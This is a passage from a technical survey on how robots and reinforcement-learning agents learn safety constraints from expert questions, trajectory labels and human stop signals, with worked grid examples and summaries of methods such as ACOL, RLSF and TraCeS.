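People who get many requests may also stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and warns that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem as "approval fatigue". This is another reason to ask few questions, besides saving the user's time. If a user approved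 97 per cent of requests whatever they were about, the robot would learn nothing from a "yes", and a plan that needs the door and a box would still have only a 30 per cent chance of being safe.

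## Asking where candidate constraints disagree

Minimax-regret queries don't require probabilities. A learner that knows how probable each of its candidate constraints is can instead ask the expert about something the candidates label differently. Whatever the expert answers, some of the candidates then become less probable.

The learner starts with a weight for each candidate constraint, such as its posterior probability after the demonstrations. It then repeatedly finds a state or trajectory that some candidates allow and others forbid, asks the expert whether it is allowed, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. If the expert never makes mistakes, the weight of every candidate that contradicts an answer drops to zero.

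### Four ways to choose a question

In uncertainty sampling, the learner queries the state whose answer it is least able to predict. For a yes-or-no question, this is the state whose probability of being allowed is closest to one half. The learner needs only a prediction for each state, so it doesn't have to list candidate constraints.

Query by committee draws a few candidates from the posterior, counts how many of them forbid each state, and selects the state with the most even split for the next query. It is useful when the posterior contains too many candidates to list, but a small committee can miss a disagreement. If candidates with a total weight of 10 per cent forbid a state, a committee of five has a 59 per cent chance of including none of them.

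Generalised binary search, described in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009), uses the complete list of candidates. It selects the question that divides the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards those inconsistent with the answer. Ordinary binary search can always halve a sorted list, but constraints have no natural order, and sometimes no question splits them evenly. Suppose each of eight candidates forbids a different cell. Any question about a cell separates only one candidate from the rest, so the search can take seven questions instead of three.

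Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm looks only one question ahead. Nowak proves that for $N$ candidates it needs at most

$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\lambda)}\right\rceil\quad\text{questions, where}\quad\lambda=\max\Big\{\frac{1+c^*}{2},\;\frac{k+1}{k+2}\Big\}.$$

Here $c^*$ is zero if some mixture of questions would get "yes" and "no" equally often under every candidate. The number $k$ is small if the learner can move from any question to any other in steps that each change the answer under only a few candidates. On the nine-cell grid, $c^*=0$ and $k=4$, so the bound is 12 questions, although three are enough. The bound is more informative about growth, since doubling the number of candidates adds about four questions to it when $c^*$ and $k$ are fixed.

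Expected information gain measures how much an answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, which is zero when one possibility is certain and largest when all are equally likely. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, given the data $\mathcal D$ so far, the gain is

$$G(x)=H[C\mid\mathcal D]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[C\mid\mathcal D,x,y],$$

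the entropy of the constraint $C$ now, minus its average entropy after the answer. Computing this directly requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use an equivalent form that needs only the current posterior:

$$G(x)=H[y\mid x,\mathcal D]-\mathbb{E}_{C}\,H[y\mid x,C].$$

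The first term measures how uncertain the learner is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain it would still be, on average, if it knew the true constraint. The difference is large when each candidate makes a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

If the candidate constraints have equal weights and the expert never errs, the second term is zero, and uncertainty sampling, generalised binary search and expected information gain all choose the same question. Query by committee approximates that choice. The rules start to choose different questions when the answers are noisy.

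### How much an answer tells the learner

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. If candidates with exactly half the weight predict "yes" and the rest predict "no", the entropy of the answer is $-2\times\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12=1$ bit. If the expert never errs, nothing is subtracted, so the learner gains one bit, the most that any yes-or-no answer can give. Uneven splits give less. In the example where each of eight candidates forbids a different cell, a question gives only 0.54 bits, because the learner already knows that the answer will probably be "allowed".

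Now suppose the expert is right 90 per cent of the time. The answer still has one bit of entropy, but part of this comes from the expert's mistakes, and the learner has to subtract that part:

$$G=1-\big(-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\big)=1-0.469=0.531\text{ bits}.$$

An error rate of 10 per cent therefore removes nearly half the information. The amount left equals the capacity of a communication channel that flips one binary digit in ten. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) uses this model of a noisy expert.

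Noise can mislead uncertainty sampling. Suppose the learner shows the expert photographs of places and asks whether a robot may go there. One photograph is clear. Candidates with 60 per cent of the weight allow the place it shows, and the expert is right 90 per cent of the time. Another photograph is so blurred that the expert would have to guess. The learner expects a "yes" with probability 0.58 for the clear photograph and 0.5 for the blurred one, so uncertainty sampling picks the blurred one. The expert's answer then gives the learner no information, whereas asking about the clear one would give 0.51 bits. Houlsby and colleagues point out that methods using only the first term of the formula can keep asking about points where the labels are noisy.

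Strict elimination also works badly with noisy answers. If an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time answers three questions, the true candidate survives all three only 73 per cent of the time, and strict elimination never restores a discarded candidate. One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. For a 95 per cent chance of getting all three questions right, Nowak's bound gives 26 repetitions of each. An exact calculation shows that five are enough, but that still means 15 answers instead of three.

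Reweighting is usually better. Nowak's version multiplies a candidate's weight by $1-\beta$ if it agrees with the answer and by $\beta$ if it disagrees, with $\beta < 1/2$. The learner can move on after a single answer and return to a question later if it still matters. Repeating a question immediately gives only 0.21 bits, compared with 0.53 for a new question that splits the weight evenly.

These calculations assume that the expert's mistakes are independent, so they don't cover a user who repeats the same mistake.

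### Row 3 again

After the demonstration on the nine-cell grid, only the three cells in row 3 are in doubt. If each is closed with probability one half, independently of the others, the eight candidates have an entropy of three bits. The answer to a question about one cell gives one bit and no information about the other two, so the learner needs three questions.

If the learner knows that row 3 is either entirely forbidden or entirely allowed, only two candidates remain, and one bit is enough to distinguish them. A question about any of the three cells provides that bit. The number of questions needed therefore depends on how the cells are related as well as on how many there are.

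A learner that isn't sure about this can split its weight between the all-or-nothing rule and independent cells, for example half each. If the expert then says (1,3) is closed, the probability that (2,3) is closed rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Asking about (2,3) then gives 0.81 bits of information, and an answer of "open" disproves the all-or-nothing rule.

The learner could also ask about a whole route, such as a walk through all of row 3. If the cells are independent, the probability that all three are open and the route is allowed is one eighth, so the answer gives 0.54 bits. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it gives one bit. Questions about long routes are therefore more useful when the doubtful states probably have the same status.

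If the cells are independent, a question about (3,3) gives as many bits as one about (1,3), even when the task is the walk to (1,3), because the formula counts all uncertainty about the constraint. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) makes the same objection to information gain in general, and points out that a learner has to specify which predictions matter before it can target them.

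Houlsby and colleagues show how to do this within the formula. They divide the unknowns into those of interest and "nuisance" ones, and average over the nuisance unknowns before computing the gain. If only (1,3) is of interest, a question about (3,3) then scores zero. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would still correctly score one bit, because the answer also determines (1,3).

### Setting a table

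Some rules concern the order of events. For example, a robot setting a table may have to put down the dinner plate before the bowl. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes a robot that learns such rules from demonstrations and then from questions. The robot asks by performing the task in the way it is most uncertain about, and a teacher judges whether the result is acceptable.

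The candidates are formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. Each formula joins several clauses with "and". A clause can require that something always holds, that something eventually happens, or that one thing does not happen until another has. The robot keeps a probability for each formula.

In the paper's example, there are two:

| Formula | Probability |
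|---|---|
| Never place the fork; eventually place the bowl; don't place the bowl until the plate is there | 0.3 |
| Never place the fork; eventually place the bowl | 0.7 |

Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, and placing the fork breaks both, so the teacher's verdict on either would not help the robot choose between the formulas. Placing only the bowl breaks the first formula and satisfies the second. The robot expects the teacher to accept this with probability 0.7, the closest to one half of any option. It therefore places only the bowl and waits for the verdict, which provides 0.88 bits of information.

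To find such an execution, the robot gives each possible outcome a score,

$$R=\sum_i P(\varphi_i)\,r_i,$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the outcome satisfies formula $\varphi_i$ and −1 if it breaks it. The probability that the teacher will accept the outcome is $(1+R)/2$, so the most uncertain outcome is the one with $R$ closest to zero. The robot then rewards itself for ending there and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to work out how. This is uncertainty sampling, but it makes the same choice as expected information gain because Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's verdicts are always correct.

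Without asking questions, this robot tends to learn too many rules. When a demonstration satisfies two formulas, the likelihood favours the one with more clauses, doubling its odds for each extra clause. If two formulas start out equally probable and one has an extra clause, the odds favour the longer one by 4 to 1 after two such demonstrations and 256 to 1 after eight, even if the teacher just happened to do things the same way each time. If the robot breaks the extra clause and the teacher accepts the result, that is strong evidence against the clause.

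In simulation, the robot had to visit waypoints and avoid threats, with up to five of each. Shah and colleagues gave it two demonstrations, then compared three ways of providing one to six further executions. The robot chose its own questions as above (active), took random actions and asked for a verdict (random), or received more demonstrations from the teacher (batch). The researchers ran 200 trials for each number of executions, with a new true formula in each trial, and scored each belief from 0 to 1 by how much its clauses overlapped with those of the true formula.

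The active condition produced beliefs closer to the true formula than the other two conditions did, and its advantage grew with the number of executions. The robot became about as confident in the batch condition as in the active one, but it was more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made it too confident in overly strict formulas, which is consistent with the doubling of the odds.

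They then tested the active method with 27 people, each of whom gave a real robot two demonstrations and judged three of its questions. Fifteen people took part in person and 12 by video. In one task, the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to be placed in that order, and the fork and knife could be placed at any time. Six of the video participants taught a different task, in which the dinner plate had to come before the bowl, the fork and knife were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

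Afterwards the robot set the table three times for each person, and all 81 results were correct. The median overlap with the true formula was 0.83. The most probable formula was exactly right for 16 people and differed by one clause for another six.

The robot could have earned its perfect score without learning exactly the right rules. When it is not asking questions, it tries to satisfy as many of the probable formulas as it can, so a robot that wrongly believes in an extra rule will still set the table correctly, only with less freedom. The overlap is therefore a better measure of what it learned. The study also had no comparison group, so the evidence that choosing questions helps comes from the simulation.

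A robot that asks questions by acting can break a constraint in the process. If its probabilities are accurate and its questions split the candidates evenly, about half of the actions it uses as questions will be violations. In the study, people judged each action only after the robot had finished, so their answers couldn't stop a mistake. A misplaced small plate does little harm, but a robot that handles hot liquids should show the action as an animation instead of performing it.

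### Choosing a controller

The table-setting robot tries to identify the whole formula, whereas the learner in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) needs only enough information to make one good choice. Lindner presents the method again in his ETH Zurich thesis, *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), where he argues that questions to people should help find a good policy, which may not require an accurate model of everything they want.

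In one of the paper's examples, a manufacturer wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95 per cent of customers like. Calories are easy to calculate, but finding out what customers like requires baking cookies and running trials. The manufacturer needs to run trials only on recipes that could turn out to be the best choice.

In the formal problem, each option is a list of numerical features $x$. Its reward $\theta^\top x$ is known, but its constraint value $\phi^\top x$ is unknown. An option is allowed if its constraint value is zero or less. Querying an option returns its constraint value plus random noise. The learner must find the allowed option with the highest reward, $x^*$, in as few queries as possible. Because the constraint value is linear in the features, querying one option also gives information about others with similar features.

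Here the candidates are all possible values of $\phi$. For each option, the learner computes an interval that very probably contains the option's constraint value, without listing the candidates. If the interval includes zero, some plausible values of $\phi$ allow the option and others forbid it.

### How many queries any method needs

To prove a lower bound, Lindner and colleagues look for the smallest change in $\phi$ that would change the right answer. The change could make $x^*$ forbidden, or it could make an option with a higher reward allowed. A learner that can't distinguish the true $\phi$ from the changed one can't be sure of its choice. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the learner may be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the expected number of queries $n$ satisfies

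$$\mathbb{E}[n]\ge 2\ln\!\Big(\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\Big)\max_{x:\,\theta^\top x\ge\theta^\top x^*}\frac{x^\top A_\lambda^{-1}x}{(\phi^\top x)^2},\qquad A_\lambda=\sum_x\lambda(x)\,xx^\top .$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the share of queries that go to option $x$. The numerator measures how uncertain the constraint value of $x$ remains under that division of queries, and the denominator is the squared distance from the constraint's boundary. The maximum covers only $x^*$ and options whose reward is at least as high, since the others can't affect the choice.

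Options close to the boundary take many queries. For a single option with $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 424 queries at a distance of 0.1 and four times that at half the distance.

With the best possible $\lambda$, the maximum is at most $d/C_{\min}^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $C_{\min}$ is the distance from the boundary to the closest option. The maximum can reach this bound when the options have nothing in common, so that querying one gives no information about the rest.

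### Adaptive constraint learning

The lower bound shows where the queries should go, but the learner can't follow it directly because it doesn't know $\phi$ or $x^*$. The algorithm ACOL (Adaptive Constraint Learning) uses the intervals instead. Suppose it has reached the following point in choosing a controller for a car:

| Controller | Reward | Interval for the constraint value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
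| A | 10 | 0.2 to 0.6 | Forbidden |
| B | 8 | −0.1 to 0.3 | Could be the best choice |
| C | 6 | −0.5 to −0.1 | Allowed |
| D | 4 | −0.4 to 0.4 | In doubt, but worse than C |

The constraint value is most uncertain for D, so a learner that tries to reduce uncertainty everywhere would query D. ACOL ignores D because C is allowed and has a higher reward than D. It allocates its queries to shrink the interval for B as much as possible, which may include querying other controllers that share B's features. If B is allowed, ACOL chooses it, and otherwise it chooses C.

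More generally, ACOL works in rounds. Each round reduces the largest uncertainty among the options that could still be the best choice, recomputes the intervals and removes options that no longer qualify. When no option is left in doubt, ACOL stops and returns the best one confirmed to be allowed. The target width of the intervals halves each round, so a round can take about four times as many queries as the one before. Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL finds the right option with probability at least $1-\delta$ and, in the worst case, needs no more queries than the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors.

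To keep its guarantee, ACOL discards the data from earlier rounds, because its narrow intervals are valid only if the queries within a round don't depend on earlier answers. A second version, G-ACOL, queries one option at a time and keeps all its data, but it needs intervals so wide that it does worse than ACOL unless someone narrows them by hand.

In tests with artificial data, every method found the right option. When Lindner and colleagues added irrelevant features, ACOL needed no more queries, while methods that spread their queries over all the options did. ACOL performed nearly as well as an oracle that already knew the constraint. With hand-tuned intervals, however, a simpler rule sometimes did better. In one set of random problems, querying the uncertain option with the highest reward beat G-ACOL.

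### The driving test

The driving simulator has a three-lane road and another car that follows a fixed path. The learner chooses from a set of ready-made controllers, each a sequence of 20 actions, and its reward depends on keeping to a target speed. The hidden constraint requires a weighted sum of bad behaviours to stay below a threshold. Getting too close to the other car has the largest weight, followed by driving backwards. Leaving the road and speeding also add to the sum.

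The learner receives only yes-or-no answers about whole controllers. ACOL needed about 100,000 answers, fewer than any other method with a guarantee. With intervals tuned by hand, it needed about 1,000, again with no wrong choices once the intervals were wide enough. At ten seconds an answer, 100,000 answers would take a person about 35 eight-hour days, and 1,000 would take less than three hours.

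Tuning the intervals is hard because nobody knows in advance how wide they need to be. Lindner and colleagues could check their choice because they knew the right controller. In a new problem, a learner whose intervals are too narrow would stop early and might recommend a forbidden controller.

The learner needs many queries largely because of how the simulator generates answers. For an option with a constraint value of $v$, on a scale from −1 to 1, the simulator answers "forbidden" with probability $(1+v)/2$. At a value of 0.1, the answer is correct only 55 per cent of the time. Such an answer gives at most 0.007 bits when the learner is deciding between 0.1 and −0.1, so the learner needs about 140 answers to gain one bit. Fewer queries would be enough if a real passenger were much more consistent about whether a ride is acceptable, which might be the case. The experiment involved no people,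 so it doesn't show how many queries would be enough in practice.

Lindner and colleagues also reused the constraint in two new situations, one with a different goal and one with the road blocked. The constraint worked in both without adjustment, whereas a penalty on the reward needed a different strength in each.

ACOL may query forbidden options while it learns, and only its final recommendation has to satisfy the constraint. This is harmless in a simulator and saves queries. In a test with ten options, a method that queried only options it knew to be allowed was much slower than G-ACOL. It got stuck in the other test problems because those problems had no connected set of safe options to explore.

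The method also requires someone to choose the features, and the constraint value has to be a weighted sum of them. The theory covers only a single constraint. If speed and noise each have their own limit, combining them in one weighted sum would let a quiet car drive too fast. Lindner and colleagues expect that their approach could be extended to several constraints.

### Candidates from Bayesian constraint inference

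All of these rules need candidate constraints, which Bayesian versions of ICRL produce. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a posterior over constraints from demonstrations that can be incomplete or imperfect. According to Liu and colleagues, the algorithm samples constraint sets by a random walk that spends more time on sets that explain the data well. The algorithm can also use the posterior from one batch of data as the prior for the next.

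These samples could serve as a committee. If 40 of 100 sampled constraint sets forbid a state, the probability that it is forbidden is about 0.4, and asking a perfect expert about it would give about 0.97 bits of information. The samples also show which states usually have the same status. If nearly every sample either forbids both (1,3) and (3,3) or allows both, one question is enough for the two.

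The learner has to update its posterior quickly after each answer because the expert is waiting. Many constraint inference methods have to plan a new policy for every candidate they consider, but the method in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) does not. The user sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the algorithm checks how well each candidate reproduces the grouping. Asking a user to put a new trajectory into one of three groups could give up to 1.58 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit from a yes-or-no question.

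The evidence for active versions is thin. Papadimitriou and colleagues say the posterior makes active learning possible, and Papadimitriou and Brown leave it to future work. The closest well-developed methods learn rewards rather than constraints. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses questions based on how much reward the current policy might be losing, not how uncertain the learner is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses where the next demonstration starts, either to reduce uncertainty about the reward or to improve the learner's performance. The same choice between reducing uncertainty and improving performance arises in constraint learning, where a bad policy may also violate constraints.

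Among recent work on constraints, GP-ACL comes closest to querying by disagreement, because it bases its requests on several sampled obstacles. Qiu and colleagues believe it is the first framework for active constraint inference in continuous state spaces. Constraint programming solves problems such as timetabling by listing the conditions a solution must meet. In that field, *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) uses questions to correct conditions that fit the examples too closely. The table-setting robot had the same problem with repeated demonstrations.

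### When every candidate is wrong

A learner that queries by disagreement never asks about a forbidden state that all the candidates allow, because the expected information gain of asking is zero. On the nine-cell grid, a learner that assumes the all-or-nothing rule needs only one question. If (1,3) is open and (3,3) is closed, asking about (1,3) leads it to conclude that the whole row is open. It then has no reason to ask about (3,3), which it wrongly allows.

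This can also happen when the list of candidates is complete but the learner uses only a sample of it. Liu and colleagues describe a faster, variational method that replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution. Its measure of fit tends to favour approximations that are too narrow, so candidates drawn from them agree more often than they should. Such agreement can be misleading. In the batch condition of the table-setting paper, more demonstrations left the robot confident in the wrong formulas.

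Surprising answers can reveal that none of the learner's candidates is correct. Suppose the expert is right 90 per cent of the time and the best remaining candidate contradicts four answers out of ten. The expert would make that many mistakes only about 1 per cent of the time, so the learner should suspect that the truth isn't on its list. Nowak proposes a version of generalised binary search designed to perform well even if no candidate is correct. But a learner that asks only where its candidates disagree may never notice a problem, because each answer matches some candidate's prediction and the weight shifts to that candidate.

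A simple safeguard is to ask about some states at random, including ones where all the candidates agree. This takes many questions if the errors are rare. If the candidates are all wrong about the same 5 per cent of states, the learner needs to ask a reliable expert 59 random questions for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. It can ask fewer questions by checking the states on its planned route, where a shared mistake would cause a violation.

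## Learning costs from trajectory labels and human stops

People often find it easier to judge what a robot has just done than to answer questions about single states. A passenger can tell that a drive was dangerous without knowing which moment made it so, and a supervisor can press a stop button without explaining why. The learner must then infer which of the robot's steps led to the label or the stop.

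*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an algorithm that learns from labels. RLSF is given the reward and the cost budget but not the cost function, and it assumes that every state-action pair has a cost of either 0 or 1. In each round, the agent runs its current policy and an evaluator labels some of the trajectories. RLSF then updates its cost estimate and uses it to improve the policy.

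The evaluator watches a whole trajectory and then labels it in segments of equal length. A segment is unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose this strict rule because people would be less consistent if they had to decide how much bad behaviour is too much.

### One bad step in a long segment

If a segment of 500 steps is unsafe, any of its steps could be the cause, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Let $p(s,a)$ be the learner's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is safe. A segment is safe only if all its steps are, so its probability of being safe is $\prod_t p(s_t,a_t)$, and the learner could choose the $p$ that makes the evaluator's labels most probable.

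This product is too small to be useful for long segments. If an untrained classifier gives each step a one-half probability of being safe, the probability that a 500-step segment is safe is about $3\times10^{-151}$. When Chirra and colleagues tried to train on this likelihood directly, the gradients soon vanished or exploded.

They therefore replace the probability of an unsafe label, $1-\prod_t p$, with $\prod_t(1-p)$. Taken literally, this is the probability that every step in the segment is unsafe, which is much too strong a reading of the label. But its logarithm is a sum with one term per step, so the loss becomes

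$$L=-\sum_{\text{safe segments}}\sum_t\log p(s_t,a_t)\;-\sum_{\text{unsafe segments}}\sum_t\log\big(1-p(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

This is ordinary classification of single steps, where each step inherits the label of its segment. Unsafe steps always get the right label, because they can't occur in a safe segment. Safe steps sometimes get the wrong one. The best solution is the share of a pair's appearances that were in safe segments,

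$$p^*(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

and the learner gives the pair a cost of 1 if this share is below one half.

Suppose that only (2,1) is forbidden on the nine-cell grid, and that the evaluator labels three whole walks from (1,1) to (3,1):

| Walk | Cells | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) | Unsafe |
| B | (1,1), (2,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) | Unsafe |
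| C | (1,1), (1,2), (2,2), (3,2), (3,1) | Safe |

After walks A and B, all five cells they visited look unsafe. After walk C, (2,2) and (3,2) no longer look unsafe, because each now has one safe and one unsafe appearance. The start and the goal have one safe appearance out of three, so the learner still wrongly forbids them. Two more safe walks would raise their share of safe appearances to three fifths, and the learner would then allow them too. The share for (2,1) would stay at zero.

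The surrogate loss does not use all the information in the labels. If the labels are correct, walk C alone shows that its five cells are safe, so only (2,1) can explain walk A's label. The original likelihood would identify (2,1) as forbidden after three walks. With the surrogate, a safe cell remains forbidden until it has appeared at least as often in safe walks as in unsafe ones.

With correct labels and enough data on every pair, the learner's only errors are forbidding pairs that are safe, so a policy that stays within the budget on the estimated cost also does so on the true cost. These errors are certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step. In practice the guarantee is only approximate, because a neural network trained on limited data doesn't reach the ideal solution.

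### Eleven benchmarks

The main tests use simulated robots. In the Circle tasks, the robot has to circle an area without crossing two boundary lines. The pendulum and swimmer must stay out of part of the space, and the cheetah, hopper and walker have a speed limit. In the Goal and Push tasks, the robot must avoid small obstacles. The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained learner that is given the true cost. Its results are from its best run, while those for RLSF are averages over six runs.

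| Task | Return, RLSF | Return, cost known | Violations, RLSF | Violations, cost known | Trajectories labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 36.4 | 45.3 | 1.9% of steps | 0.4% | 890 |
| Car Circle | 9.4 | 14.3 | 0.54% | 0.84% | 1,063 |
| Biased Pendulum | 721 | 717 | 0% | 0% | 3,939 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 16.1 | 22.6 | 0.01% | 3.91% | 647 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,113 | 2,787 | 0.06% | 0.42% | 4,113 |
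| Hopper | 1,409 | 1,705 | 0.29% | 0.19% | 1,925 |
| Walker | 2,783 | 2,947 | 0.05% | 0.16% | 4,170 |
| Point Goal | 24.7 | 26.2 | Cost 35.1 (limit 40) | 34.2 | 7,892 |
| Car Goal | 24.3 | 27.4 | Cost 41.3 (limit 40) | 41.7 | 3,867 |
| Point Push | 2.7 | 6.0 | Cost 30.5 (limit 35) | 26.1 | 6,409 |
| Car Push | 1.5 | 3.1 | Cost 27.7 (limit 35) | 20.5 | 3,368 |

RLSF is usually about as safe as the learner that knows the cost, and it earns at least 80 per cent of that learner's return on six of the eleven tasks. On Car Circle it earns only 65 per cent, which fits the bias towards forbidding too much. Raising the budget by hand improved that result, but nobody knows in advance how far it can safely be raised.

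A cost learned with one robot can also be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues used the cost from the Point robot to train a four-legged robot on the Circle task without new labels. It broke the constraint on 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 0.63 per cent for the same robot trained on the true cost, and earned about three quarters as much reward.

The number of labelled trajectories is a poor guide to the evaluator's effort. In the first seven tasks, each trajectory gets a single label. In Goal and Push, the segment length is one, so every step needs a label. Point Goal's 7,892 trajectories, each 1,000 steps long, therefore require 7.9 million labels, which would take about 274 eight-hour days at one label a second. Marking only the collisions would be faster, but watching the recordings at 50 steps a second would still take 44 hours, compared with about two and a half hours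 for Point Circle.

The short segments were necessary because contact with an obstacle lasts only a few steps, which are hard to locate from labels on long segments. Three driving tasks also needed them because the untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been unsafe, and without safe segments the learner can't identify which behaviour is safe. So the RLSF results show that whole-trajectory labels can be enough when violations are easy to locate and some early behaviour is safe. A script generated all the labels from the true cost, so the experiments don't show how well RLSF works when human labellers make mistakes.

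### Showing only what is new

RLSF shows the evaluator every novel trajectory and no others. A state is novel if it appears in none of the trajectories shown so far, and a trajectory is novel if it contains at least a set number of novel states. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed and would pick familiar trajectories, but the text states the rule clearly.) Requests for feedback therefore become less frequent as the agent's behaviour settles.

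Measuring uncertainty with a committee would require training several networks. Measuring novelty takes only a count, and novelty is a reasonable substitute because a classifier tends to be wrong about states it hasn't seen. Chirra and colleagues confirmed that their classifier was less accurate on novel trajectories. In one comparison, selecting trajectories by novelty gave better results with about 1,950 trajectories than selecting them at random or by the classifier's own uncertainty did with 2,000.

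But a state can be familiar and still uncertain. On the nine-cell grid, the learner needs two more safe walks to clear the start and the goal. Repeating walk C would provide them, but walk C no longer contains a new cell, so the evaluator never sees the repeats. The surrogate loss relies on repeated safe labels, which the learner stops requesting under the novelty rule. A wrong label can also go uncorrected, because the rule doesn't prompt the learner to show a familiar state again. The rule can also waste the evaluator's time on new states that are obviously safe.

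Whether a state counts as new depends on how the learner groups continuous states. RLSF multiplies the vector describing a state by a random matrix and uses the signs of the results as the state's code. Vectors that point in similar directions usually get the same code, and doubling a vector never changes its code. A car twice as far from the centre and moving twice as fast could therefore count as a state the evaluator has already seen, even if only the faster car is breaking the speed limit.

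The agent also has to reach a state before anyone can label it. When the learner wrongly allows a region, the policy goes there and gets corrected, but when it wrongly forbids one, the policy avoids it and never collects the safe trajectories that would correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this avoidance, together with forgetting, explains why RLSF became too cautious when it kept only about two rounds of labels.

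### Unknown costs and an unknown budget

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) drops the assumption that the learner knows the budget. Its labels are also slightly different, showing whether the run has broken the limit by a given step. Later steps can't undo a violation.

TraCeS gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors to get the probability that the run is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.2, the probability is 0.19, mostly because of the third step. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, here 0.01, 0.02 and 1.61. To make at least 90 per cent of runs acceptable, TraCeS requires the policy to keep its average total cost below $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105. This is stricter than necessary, because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

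Low and colleagues compared TraCeS with RLSF on eight tasks with a true cost limit of 25, which was given only to RLSF. TraCeS's average cost was below the limit in all eight tasks, and RLSF's in seven. TraCeS also earned more reward in six tasks and used fewer labelled trajectories in six. RLSF had far lower costs on most tasks, though this didn't always reduce its reward. On the walker task, RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS with a cost of 0.3, compared with 24.1 for TraCeS, but it needed 15,227 labelled trajectories, while TraCeS needed 5,735.

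In these tests, each trajectory had a label every 20 steps. A person would only have to mark the moment of the first violation, which determines the other labels. With one label at the end of each of 5,000 trajectories, TraCeS exceeded the limit on two of four tasks.

TraCeS also replaces novelty with a measure of uncertainty. It samples the model's prediction of each trajectory's total cost repeatedly, then requests labels for the trajectories whose predictions vary most relative to their average. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, this rule met the limit on all twelve tasks tested, while random choice met it on ten. Nobody has compared the uncertainty rule with novelty inside the same algorithm, so it is unclear how much of the advantage over RLSF comes from the choice of trajectories.

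When 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, three tasks stayed within the cost limit, but the hopper's average cost rose from 18 to 34, well over it. In a small test, a human annotator labelled whether a simulated cheetah fell over. With TraCeS, 20 of 30 runs were acceptable, compared with 15 of 30 with RLSF, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A model of when people press stop

A stop can come before the violation. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a supervisor looks ahead and becomes more likely to intervene as the expected danger grows:

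$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-e^{-\alpha\,C(s)},\qquad C(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

Here $C(s)$ is the cost the supervisor expects if the agent continues from $s$ with policy $\pi$. The conference poster *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) describes $\alpha$ as the supervisor's "worriedness". The discount factor $\gamma$ is also the supervisor's and sets how far ahead they look.

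A small change in $\gamma$ can greatly change how early the supervisor stops the agent. Suppose an agent heads straight for a hazard that incurs a cost of 1 on a single step, $\alpha=1$, and the supervisor decides independently at each step whether to stop it. Half of all stops come at least 8 steps before the hazard when $\gamma=0.8$, and at least 211 steps before it when $\gamma=0.98$. A learner that assumes the wrong $\gamma$ will therefore misjudge where the hazard is.

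The learner starts with a prior over cost functions, and updates it both when the supervisor stops the agent and when the supervisor lets it continue:

$$P(c\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_{i\in\text{stopped}}\big(1-e^{-\alpha C_i}\big)\prod_{j\in\text{not stopped}}e^{-\alpha C_j}.$$

Suppose an agent at (1,1) is about to walk through (2,1) to (3,1), and exactly one of those two cells is a hazard. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the supervisor stops it at the start with probability 0.55 if the hazard is (2,1) and 0.47 if it is (3,1). A stop shifts the odds only slightly, to 1.16 to 1 in favour of (2,1). If the agent later steps from (3,2) down to (3,1) and the supervisor doesn't stop it, the odds rise to about 7 to 1. Here, as in RLSF, the learner locates the hazard mostly from behaviour that the supervisor accepts.

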